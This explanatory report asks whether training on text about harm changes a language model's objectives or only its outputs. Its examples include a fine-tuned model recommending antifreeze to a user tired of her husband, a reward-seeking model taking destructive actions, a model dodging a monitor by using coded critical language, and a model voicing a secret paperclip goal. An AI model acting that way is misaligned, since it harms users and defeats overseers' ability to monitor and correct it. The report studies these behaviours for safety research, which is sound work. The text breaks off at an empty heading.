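# Does training on facts about harm change a model's objectives or only its outputs?

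## What the question asks: facts, beliefs, outputs and objectives

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Much of that writing concerns harm, including encyclopaedia articles on poisons, court reports of fraud, histories of massacres, and a growing body of fiction and research about AI systems that turn against their users. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such text only adds to what a model knows and can say or also changes what it tends to pursue. If it does change what the model pursues, choosing the training text is a safety decision.

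Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on an encyclopaedia article about antifreeze poisoning that covers symptoms, treatment and a few murder trials. The developer trains a second copy on several thousand chats in which users complain about their spouses and the assistant recommends antifreeze. Both copies can now state that antifreeze is toxic, but the second was also trained to recommend it and will probably do so again when someone mentions a difficult marriage. It is harder to tell whether the second copy now aims to cause deaths or has only learned to give that response, and whether the article changed the first copy in any way beyond teaching it some toxicology.

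### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the procedure. The model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Gradient descent then makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. For instance, the model learns from the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* to assign a higher probability to "way" after "unhappy in its own".

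In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of an article on poisoning in the same way as those of a murderer's monologue in a novel. To predict both well, it needs information about poisons and some skill at writing like a murderer. Pretraining doesn't test whether the model would poison anyone. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it also puts no direct pressure on the model to produce true text, only plausible continuations. A pretrained model can therefore write as many different characters, or personas, and later training has to bring out the helpful assistant among them.

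Midtraining continues next-word prediction on documents that developers select or write for a purpose. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) study midtraining meant to improve a model's conduct. Their documents resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than chats, and set out facts, rules or motives intended to influence the model later. When the documents are machine-written and all state one chosen set of facts, researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

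Post-training then makes the model an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. Because the score often depends on the result, not on how the model reached it, reinforcement learning seems more likely to produce objectives, but it doesn't guarantee them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a reflex than a plan to get past the monitor,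 because the training environment was so narrow.

### Four things that can change

Training can alter four things in a model, and it is easy to measure one of them and draw conclusions about another.

- Knowledge is the information that the model can retrieve and use.
- A belief is what the model treats as true across varied questions and in its internal representations, which can differ from what it asserts.
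- An output is what the model says or does in reply to one given input.
- An objective is a disposition to bring about a certain result. It shows when the model chooses different means to that result in different situations and accepts costs for it.

Training has changed only the model's knowledge if the copy trained on articles can correctly answer a toxicologist's question that it would have got wrong before, but still gives the same advice on marriage.

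As an example of a change in belief, suppose a model has seen both the claim that a sweetener is harmless and the claim that it damages the kidneys. Training on hundreds of invented articles might shift the model from believing the second claim to believing the first. It would then recommend the sweetener to people it was trying to help. A few of its outputs would change, which is how anyone could detect the new belief, but its aim would still be to help. Smith and colleagues warn against assuming that such training has worked, and cite experiments in which models often failed to adopt implausible claims.

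Training can change a model's outputs with little or no change in its beliefs or objectives. In one example from the same paper, a model is fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model is producing a trained response to the name, and it probably has no objective concerning what Alice comes to think.

Training can also change what a model pursues without changing what it says. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on documents about a rulebook for assigning crews to trading ships, then fine-tuned two versions of it. In one version's fine-tuning data, 2 percent of the examples favoured the cheapest crew over the crew that the rulebook required. In chat, the two versions described and endorsed the rulebook about equally often. When the required crew was not the cheapest, the version trained on those examples followed the rulebook 13 percent of the time, compared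 with 90 percent for the other version. Most of the study's conditions rest on a single training run, but a gap this large would be hard to attribute to chance.

Belief may sound like the vaguest item on the list, yet it has a workable measure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded prompts to models about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with an unknown result. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the replies to a case. For a yes-or-no decision the assumption reads

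logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit turns a probability into log-odds, and α and β are constants fitted to each prompt. The stronger the belief, the likelier the action, with a tipping point at the value of z that makes the right-hand side zero. If a model's replies had no common source, a z inferred from some of them would not predict the rest. For highly capable models it did, with a concordance index (the share of comparisons that the predictions rank correctly) between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models did much worse.

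The method covers beliefs about a single yes-or-no fact and does not extend to values. It also does not establish whether a belief belongs to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning. They found that beliefs had shifted along the way, so a belief may belong only to one conversation. Objectives might likewise belong only to a persona that the model sometimes writes as.

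### What counts as an objective

The definition of an objective given above is close to an older one in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether language agents can have beliefs and desires, quotes Robert Stalnaker's formulation: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this definition, the same act can come from different desires, depending on the person's beliefs. Someone who serves antifreeze may want to kill, or may think the bottle holds syrup. According to Smith and colleagues, an observer who knows any two of a subject's beliefs, desires and actions can guess at the third. Observers can fairly safely assume that animals want food, safety and mates, but they usually know neither the desires nor the beliefs of a language model.

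An objective differs from a habit in how behaviour responds when circumstances change. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, it has probably just learnt that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would stop once the bluff had no chance of working. By the same standard, the chat-trained copy has a habit if it keeps recommending antifreeze after the user explains that it cannot work. It would show an objective if it stopped recommending antifreeze, looked for another way to the same end, and persisted even when that meant giving up something else it had been trained to get.

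Failure to reach a result is weak evidence that the objective is missing, because the model may simply lack the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about tests in which a model navigates a grid. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for it with a ratio:

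goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of the model's abilities − random score)

Everitt and colleagues tested each skill a task needs separately to estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. The ratio is 1 if the model does everything it can and 0 if it does no better than chance. On small tasks with toy blocks, most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1. Models often measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. However, the prompt gave the models their goal, so the ratio measures how hard a model works at an assigned goal and can't be used to identify one acquired in training. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), whose tests were in toy environments, proposes a criterion that doesn't require naming a goal in advance. It counts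 behaviour as goal-directed if the behaviour looks near-optimal for many simple reward functions.

Some authors prefer not to speak of objectives at all. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but consider it an open question whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for them to have desires. In the published version of their paper, they mention a model trained on the board game Othello whose moves, on one analysis, came from thousands of one-off rules rather than a few principles applied in pursuit of a win. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. "Disposition" is therefore a safer word than "objective", because it implies only a tendency that recurs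 across many inputs, not a result that the tendency serves.

Interpretationists, on the other side, hold that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when assuming it has them predicts its actions well enough. Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic version of this view. This report can leave much of the dispute unsettled, because a sceptic about machine desires can still accept that one model changes its means to reach the same result and another does not. Experiments can detect that difference, and it matters for safety whether or not we say the models have desires.

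### Three kinds of training text

"Harmful text" covers three kinds of material that researchers and journalists often treat as one. Facts about harm describe harmful acts, methods or events, as the article on antifreeze does. Descriptions of AI misbehaviour are accounts, usually in the third person, of AI systems deceiving, cheating or attacking people, such as a news story about a chatbot that recommended poison. Demonstrations are texts in which the assistant itself does something harmful, such as the chats about difficult spouses.

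The same sentence about antifreeze could appear in an article, a story or a demonstration and teach the same toxicology, but the model's role differs in each. An article on poisoning contains no information about how AI assistants behave. A story about a chatbot that poisons someone does include such information, and a model that later has to write as an AI assistant could draw on it. Training on a demonstration directly raises the probability that the assistant gives that reply, so the model doesn't need to infer how an assistant would behave.

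Real training sets can mix descriptions of a behaviour with demonstrations of it. The midtraining documents used by Baines and colleagues were nominally descriptions, but many contained worked examples of AI dispatchers obeying the rulebook. When the researchers replaced the examples for two rules with general descriptions of the same length, midtraining was less effective at making the models follow those rules. An effect attributed to "documents about" a behaviour may therefore come partly from demonstrations in those documents.

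### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves harmfully across a broad range of unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code. It is called "emergent" because it appears mainly in larger or more capable models. According to the overview in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other groups have since produced it with bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks, and in reasoning models too. All these training sets consist of demonstrations, so the results are not by themselves evidence that training on facts about harm has a similar effect.

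The definition doesn't imply an objective either. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad yet uneven across questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a model which refused to give a napalm recipe suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user tired of her husband. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. A model with the objective of causing harm would be unlikely to refuse the napalm request. The pattern fits a changed disposition, or a persona that appears on some prompts, better than it fits a stable objective.

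### The common tests

Multiple-choice tests present a situation and a few lettered options. Researchers count the model's choices or measure the probability it gives each option, and these probabilities can reveal a shift too small to appear in sampled answers. Such a test measures knowledge when the questions are factual, and begins to measure belief when it asks about the same fact in many ways. When the questions are about conduct, it measures an output, namely the option the model selects in a described situation. It can provide some evidence about objectives if the scenarios set a motive against a stated rule and vary the drawbacks of each option, though those drawbacks are hypothetical.

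Open chat questions let the model answer in its own words. The standard set for emergent misalignment, described in the methods of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, has eight questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removes incoherent answers. A single answer is an output, and a raised rate of harmful answers over many questions shows a disposition. The questions cannot show an objective, because they give the model nothing to achieve and nothing to give up. Betley and colleagues themselves caution that the scores may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. Smith and colleagues add that there is hardly any difference between acting and talking for a model that only chats, so it has no separate actions to compare with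 what it says.

In tasks with tools, the model runs commands, edits files or sends messages, usually in a simulated workplace, and researchers record its actions. If they also block the easy route to a result, or make the result harder to reach, the task can measure an objective. Chat questions can miss what such tasks reveal. Baines and colleagues cite a model trained to seek reward that took destructive actions to get it but looked the same as an ordinary model in chat. However, tool tasks are harder to interpret, because a model may fail for lack of skill, respond automatically in a way that happens to look planned, or treat the set-up as a story and play a role in it.

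## Theoretical arguments for and against a change of objectives

Some theorists expect language models to learn facts about harm without adopting harmful objectives, just as a toxicologist can learn how antifreeze kills without coming to want anyone dead. Others think a model's conduct depends on what it has read about systems like itself. Their arguments lead to different predictions for training on articles about harm, stories about misbehaving AI systems, and chats in which the assistant does the harm.

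### Belief and desire

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that belief alone never moves anyone to act. A person who believes that a bottle holds poison will keep it away from the children or pour it into a drink, depending on what that person wants. Philosophers who follow Hume treat belief and desire as separate kinds of mental state. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person should drop it when the evidence contradicts it, whereas a desire is a tendency to make the world fit it, and no discovery about the world refutes it.

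Applied to training, the argument is that facts about harm supply only information, and information alone does not give anyone a new final desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake. The conclusion is that an article on antifreeze can change how a model pursues its existing aims but not what it ultimately pursues. The article may well give the model new intermediate aims. For example, a model that already aims to keep children safe might start to recommend storing antifreeze on high shelves.

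The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on a similar separation in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Under this thesis, a system could know everything about human suffering and have no goal of preventing or causing it. The two ideas support each other, but Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong about motivation.

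Hume's point may not carry over to a neural network. He was writing about what a belief can do by itself, whereas training is a causal process that changes the system. A network has no separate stores for beliefs and desires. When gradient descent makes a sentence about poison more probable, it adjusts whichever weights help, and some of those weights may also affect what the model does as an assistant. People also sometimes come to want things by reading about them, which is consistent with Hume's view.

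There is some evidence that reading about a trait and displaying it share internal representations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes work on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts. Features for secrecy, sarcasm and flattery were strongly active when a model read about people who behaved in those ways. When researchers artificially activated the same features, the assistant became secretive, sarcastic or flattering. But this doesn't show that ordinary reading leaves a lasting change in conduct, because the researchers had to activate the features themselves.

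Hume's argument therefore can't rule out that training on a fact produces a new objective as a side effect, though it gives no reason to expect one from the fact itself. The argument is still useful for describing how models can differ, as the two ship-crew models of Baines and colleagues did. Knowledge of a rule and a tendency to follow it can vary separately, even when the same weights hold both.

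### Prediction without objectives

Another reason to expect no change in objectives is that pretraining may not create any. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is best understood as a simulator, and Murray Shanahan and co-authors similarly described chatbots as role-players in 2023. Since pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, a model must represent people who have goals but need not have those goals itself. On this view, any goals in the output belong to the characters the model simulates.

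Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate this with a story. They gave a pretrained Claude model an opening in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. The model continued with David hesitating and then writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model must represent David's ambition and his dilemma, but it does not have to want the job.

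The argument is weak where it infers what training produces from what training rewards. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced animals that want food, warmth and company. A system trained only to predict might likewise develop aims, though nobody has shown that pretrained models do. Training after pretraining weakens the inference further. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate. If such a network pursues a goal, the goal cannot come from a character in its training text, because it had none.

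Theorists consequently disagree about what a finished assistant is. Marks and colleagues set out a range of positions:

- On the "operating system" view, the model stays close to a neutral simulation engine, and only the assistant character pursues anything.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant as a mask.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model trained to keep users talking could learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention, and so pursue engagement even if no single persona wanted it.

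They also report a test that bears on the strict operating-system view. A user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the user reports the result. A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, but the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference for the liked task persisted across 50 versions, which the researchers built from five liked and five disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin went with which. The pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50 percent.

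The model was completing the user's text, so post-training had changed more than the assistant's lines. This is evidence against the view that the model only predicts text, but it falls well short of showing a hidden agent, because a crude filter against harmful topics could produce much the same result. There is also evidence against such an agent. When the researchers typed a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a computer notebook file. A model with strong aims of its own would presumably have shown some sign of them there. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the matter.

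If the simulator view is right, training on text about harm gives a model more material for harmful characters and makes them more convincing, but it doesn't give the model an objective. A harmful character with access to email and a bank account can still do real damage, even if the objective is the character's and not the model's.

### Training text as evidence about the assistant

If the assistant is a character, the model has to work out what that character is like. Marks and colleagues propose that the model treats each training example as evidence, as if asking what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt. Characters who would probably have given it become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The strict form of the idea treats fine-tuning as an approximation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. With two candidate personas,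 one harmful and one harmless, the rule is

odds of harmful after the text = odds before × (probability of the text if harmful / probability of the text if harmless)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.05 that the assistant is harmful, or odds of about 0.053.

- A factual article on antifreeze is equally likely whichever persona the assistant has, because toxicologists write such articles regardless of what chatbots are like. The ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.05.
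- A set of documents about AI misbehaviour is twice as likely if assistants are harmful. The odds double to about 0.105, and the probability rises to about 0.095.
- In one demonstration, the assistant recommends antifreeze to a user with a difficult husband. The harmful persona would do this with probability 0.5 and the harmless one with probability 0.01. The ratio is 50, the odds rise to about 2.6, and the probability rises to about 0.72.

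The rule can explain why a demonstration should affect a model far more than an article containing the same toxicology. But this result depends on several assumptions, each of which could be false.

The article is harmless only because it is equally likely under each persona. If each article were even 1 percent more likely under the harmful persona, a hundred independent articles would raise that persona's probability from 0.05 to about 0.12. The model's estimates come from whatever patterns exist in its training text, including accidental ones, so toxicology could count as evidence about chatbots even though it is hard to think of a reason why it should.

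Independence matters just as much for the documents about AI misbehaviour. If six sets of documents each independently doubled the odds, the probability would rise to about 0.77, higher than after the single demonstration. But a thousand machine-written stories with the same message are closer to one piece of evidence repeated a thousand times. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent discounts the repetition.

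The calculation also allows only two personas. Suppose there is a third, careless persona that gives dangerous advice without meaning harm, with a starting probability of 0.10 and the same 0.5 chance of recommending antifreeze. After the demonstration, the harmful persona then has a probability of only about 0.30, and the careless one about 0.60. Marks and colleagues mention sarcasm as another possible explanation for bad medical advice. Unlike a malicious persona, a careless or sarcastic one may have no objective, so evidence of bad character isn't always evidence of a harmful objective.

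Context can remove nearly all of a demonstration's effect. If the user had asked for an example of terrible advice, the harmless persona might comply with probability 0.4 and the harmful one with probability 0.5. The probability of the harmful persona would then rise only from 0.05 to about 0.06. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, where training on insecure code does not make a model broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly request such code. They compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and not bullying.

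Finally, gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, partly because of the coin-flip result. They also cite small pretrained models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, rather than choosing among abilities they already had. Even where the rule works, a probability of 0.72 predicts a mixture of harmful and harmless replies, much like the mixture the insecure-code models produced.

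### From descriptions to conduct

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to predictions and stories about AI systems in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he posted in March 2025 under the name TurnTrout. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The text used for training contains many predictions and stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power.
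2. A model can apply facts from its training to its own behaviour when the prompt doesn't mention them. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.
3. A model trained as an assistant identifies the assistant as an AI system.
4. Text that predicts AI misbehaviour can therefore help to bring it about.

This is consistent with Hume's view that a belief needs a desire to produce an act, because the model's habit of prediction takes the place of the desire. The belief is about the model's own character, and pretraining taught the model to write what it expects, so a model that expects the assistant to deceive will write a deceptive assistant. A person, by contrast, can believe that the people in his family drink too much and still decide to stay sober. The practical effect depends on how much the habit of prediction still controls the assistant's behaviour after later training.

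Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Nothing in the model's post-training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from such writing. But the researchers had already written that the assistant had a secret goal. The reply therefore shows what the model draws on when it has to portray a sinister AI, but provides no evidence that it would act like one without that prompt.

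Critics of Turner objected that a sufficiently capable model would discover deception on its own, however carefully developers filtered its training text. Turner replied that he worried repeated training on the claim that AI systems deceive would strengthen a model's tendency to deceive. He was not trying to keep models ignorant of deception, but he doubted that learning about it later, from a prompt, would have as strong an effect. He said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical". Researchers have since tested for it by changing the pretraining text.

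### Harmless tests of the mechanism

Researchers can study out-of-context reasoning without harmful material. In an early experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although this training contained no German replies.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse step, inferring a chatbot's identity from its behaviour. They invented three chatbots. Pangolin responds in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl prefers words that begin with a vowel. For each chatbot, they fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbot but gave no examples of its behaviour. They then put a few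 sample replies into a conversation and asked the model for its name.

After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when there were no earlier replies. It almost never gave one of the other names. So the model had connected the German in its context to a description found only in its training data. But GPT-4o failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl by name, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

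Another experiment by Imran and colleagues is closer to Turner's worry. They trained GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl in seven rounds, raising the share of vowel words in the examples from 30–40 percent in the first round to over 90 percent in the last. A model that had first learned the descriptions averaged about half vowel words after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven to reach that level. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference.

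The descriptions made later demonstrations work faster, as the persona calculation also predicts. With the invented numbers above, a demonstration would raise the probability of a harmful persona to about 0.84 if it followed the documents about AI misbehaviour, compared with 0.72 on its own. A developer who tested a model between the two stages might see little wrong with it. The evidence for the persona explanation is incomplete, though. Axolotl was the only chatbot in the experiment, and GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl in the later rounds even as its replies became more Axolotl-like. It may have forgotten the earlier training, or the descriptions may have helped in some way that did not involve a persona.

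Text can also teach a model a procedure that nobody has demonstrated to it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, generated short computer functions that turn one whole number into another. In one version of the experiment, they first trained models on the code of 100 functions together with worked examples of running them. They then added the code of 100 other functions with no examples, and tested whether the models could give the right outputs for these without seeing the code again. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

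loss on an instruction = −log p(s | c)

loss on an example = −log p(y | c, x)

Here c is the name of the task, s is the code, x is an input and y is the correct output. The loss on an instruction does not contain y, so a model could in principle learn to recite the code perfectly and still be unable to run it.

In practice the models learned to run some of the code. In one comparison, Qwen3-14B learned about as well from a single piece of code as from 100 worked examples. But Cook and colleagues found that training on an instruction alone did not produce the behaviour. The models also needed worked examples for other functions to learn how instructions relate to actions in general. Even then they were less reliable than when the code was in the prompt. Ordinary pretraining text is full of instructions with examples of their use, so large models may learn some of this general relationship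 without a special curriculum.

Neither experiment trains a model on statements that conflict with its example behavior, as happens when a developer trains a polite assistant on top of text about treacherous ones. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested such a conflict on a small scale. They fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2 7B on examples in which it helped with broken objects and refused to give advice about injured body parts. They added statements that chatbots should always answer questions about certain body parts absent from the examples. Across 20 training runs, the statements raised the log-odds of answering by 0.58 on average, with a margin of error of 0.36.

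This effect is real but small. Meinke and Evans equate it with an answer's probability rising from 1 to 3 percent. The true rise is slightly smaller, since a change of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would take 1 percent to just under 2. They had prepared 200 phrasings of each statement, so the repetitions clearly did not have the effect of 200 independent pieces of evidence. In a separate task, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. These models are old, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones, but the experiment suggests that demonstrations usually outweigh descriptions when the two conflict.

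Meinke and Evans consider situations that a model's demonstrations of good behaviour do not cover. They imagine a model that has read, in documents from 2023, that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, and has then learned good behaviour from chats dated no later than 2023. In 2028, the model could follow the example of the chats or act out the prediction. The chats do not determine which it will do, because none of them is from 2028.

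All of these experiments test replies and procedures. Answering in German serves no further goal, and a model that runs a function it has read about has gained an ability rather than an objective. Turner's argument holds only if the same mechanism also works for traits such as deceitfulness, and if those traits persist when they put the model at a disadvantage. The harmless tests make it more plausible that the mechanism works for such traits, but they don't address whether the traits would persist.

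### Whether alignment is deep enough to protect

The effect of harmful text also depends on how well later training counteracts it. In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that later training offers very little protection, because rewarding good replies to sample prompts reinforces separate dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless without giving the model any ability to weigh them against one another. On this view, when a prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, as when a professor asks for a realistic example of an atrocity to use in an ethics class, the reply depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly.

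Millière cites studies of fine-tuned models suggesting that preference training mostly changes the first few words of a reply and leaves the abilities from pretraining almost untouched. Training on a few malicious examples, and sometimes even on harmless ones, can bring the harmful behaviour back. Millière also tried attacks of this kind on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but it then gave the harmful answer anyway. People fall for such tricks too, especially when they are rushed, but Millière thinks they resist far better because they can stop and consider which duty matters more.

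If Millière is right, the contrast between good and bad objectives does not describe these models well. They would still hold harmful knowledge, guarded only by shallow refusals, and an attacker could extract it without changing their objectives. Millière does not recommend removing the knowledge, because biochemistry has many good uses and a model often needs it to recognise a dangerous request. He would prefer to train models to reason about conflicts between norms. He sees promise in OpenAI's attempts to train models to consult written safety policies as they reason, although o1 still failed against 28 percent of the strongest attacks on one benchmark. Both o1 and R1 are early reasoning models, so their failures are better evidence about the training method than about how often current systems fail.

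One possible reply to Millière is that safety may not require humanlike moral reasoning. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though not written as a response to him, argues that an AI system's motivations only need to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. A large enough collection of dispositions could do that without deliberation. The reply works better against accidents than against misuse, because an attacker will look for inputs where the dispositions fail. The essay also leaves open the case of a system that pursues a distant result and finds a harmful route to it that its dispositions do not rule out.

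The coin-flip test supports a different reply, that Claude Sonnet 4.5's dispositions were broader than a list of patches for known prompts. Post-training affected how the model completed a user's sentence, a kind of text far from its training examples. Those dispositions could still be shallow in Millière's main sense, because a model can avoid an unpleasant topic everywhere without judging which of two norms should take priority.

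### What each view predicts

The table applies each view to the three kinds of training text. Some entries go beyond what the views' defenders have published.

| View | Facts about harm | Descriptions of AI misbehaviour | Demonstrations by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire are separate | More knowledge, and better means to existing aims | New beliefs about AI systems, with no new final aim | No firm prediction, since the argument concerns information and not practice |
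| The model is a simulator | More convincing writing about harm | More material for harmful AI characters | A more harmful assistant character, with any objective belonging to the character |
| Text is evidence about the assistant's persona | No change if the text is equally likely under every persona | A modest shift, larger if the documents count as independent evidence | A large shift, unless the prompt gives an innocent reason for the behaviour |
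| Misalignment can be self-fulfilling | Little change, because the text is not about AI systems | Some of the described conduct without demonstrations, and faster learning from later ones | A direct effect, stronger if descriptions came first |
| Alignment is shallow | Knowledge that stays within reach of a clever prompt | Changed dispositions on some prompts, with no stable objective | Changed replies to similar prompts, and easy loss of trained refusals |

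## Pretraining experiments that add or remove text about harm in the world

All five views predict that ordinary text about harm, with no AI system in it, adds mainly to what a model knows. Researchers can test this by pretraining models on different amounts of such text, and several groups have trained models this way using text about biological threats, abuse and violence. Most of them wanted to build safer models rather than study objectives, so they measured knowledge and offensive or harmful replies much more often than the models' choices.

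### Capabilities and dispositions

Removing a capability leaves a model unable to do something, while changing a disposition alters what it tends to do, even if it could still do otherwise. A toxicologist who forgets everything she knew about poisons has lost a capability, but her character may be unchanged. If she instead resolves never to discuss poisons with strangers, she has changed a disposition and kept her knowledge. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should pursue capability control and alignment separately. It holds that a limit on capability should work even when someone attacks the model, whereas alignment often depends on context and preferences.

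Capabilities and dispositions also need different tests. To find out whether a capability is gone, researchers try to bring it back with examples, adversarial prompts and further training, because a suppressed ability can look like a missing one. To study a disposition, they need to let the model choose between things it can do, since a model that can't make a toxin will fail to help a poisoner whatever its disposition.

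Two results would help show whether reading about harm corrupts a model. If researchers removed a model's knowledge of harm and its willingness to cause harm stayed the same, knowledge and willingness would be separable. If models that had read more about harm were easier to steer away from it, then reading about harm would not always corrupt a model, though it still might under other conditions.

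### Filtering out text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. To find this text, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They flagged as suspect any training document with two or more of these terms, which was about 8 percent of the pretraining collection.

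The strong filter removed every suspect document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final 50 billion it passed suspect documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. For example, advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens could match the list of terms and still pass the classifier.

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' lower scores were not due to less training. The main test, WMDP-Bio, used multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half of the questions correctly. The filtered models did worse, and they scored at chance level on a version that did not show the answer options. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense were not noticeably lower.

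The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

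These tests measured whether the models answered correctly, not whether they were willing to cause harm. The models also lacked the instruction training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant that can comply with requests or refuse them. The nearest evidence comes from an open-book test of 1,000 questions. When the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still use such facts when someone supplied them. However, answering an exam question doesn't show a desire to hurt anyone, and there is no reason to expect reluctance from a model that nobody has trained to refuse.

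Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities. Like the earlier result, this one concerns the models' knowledge rather than their objectives.

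### Training refusals without the knowledge

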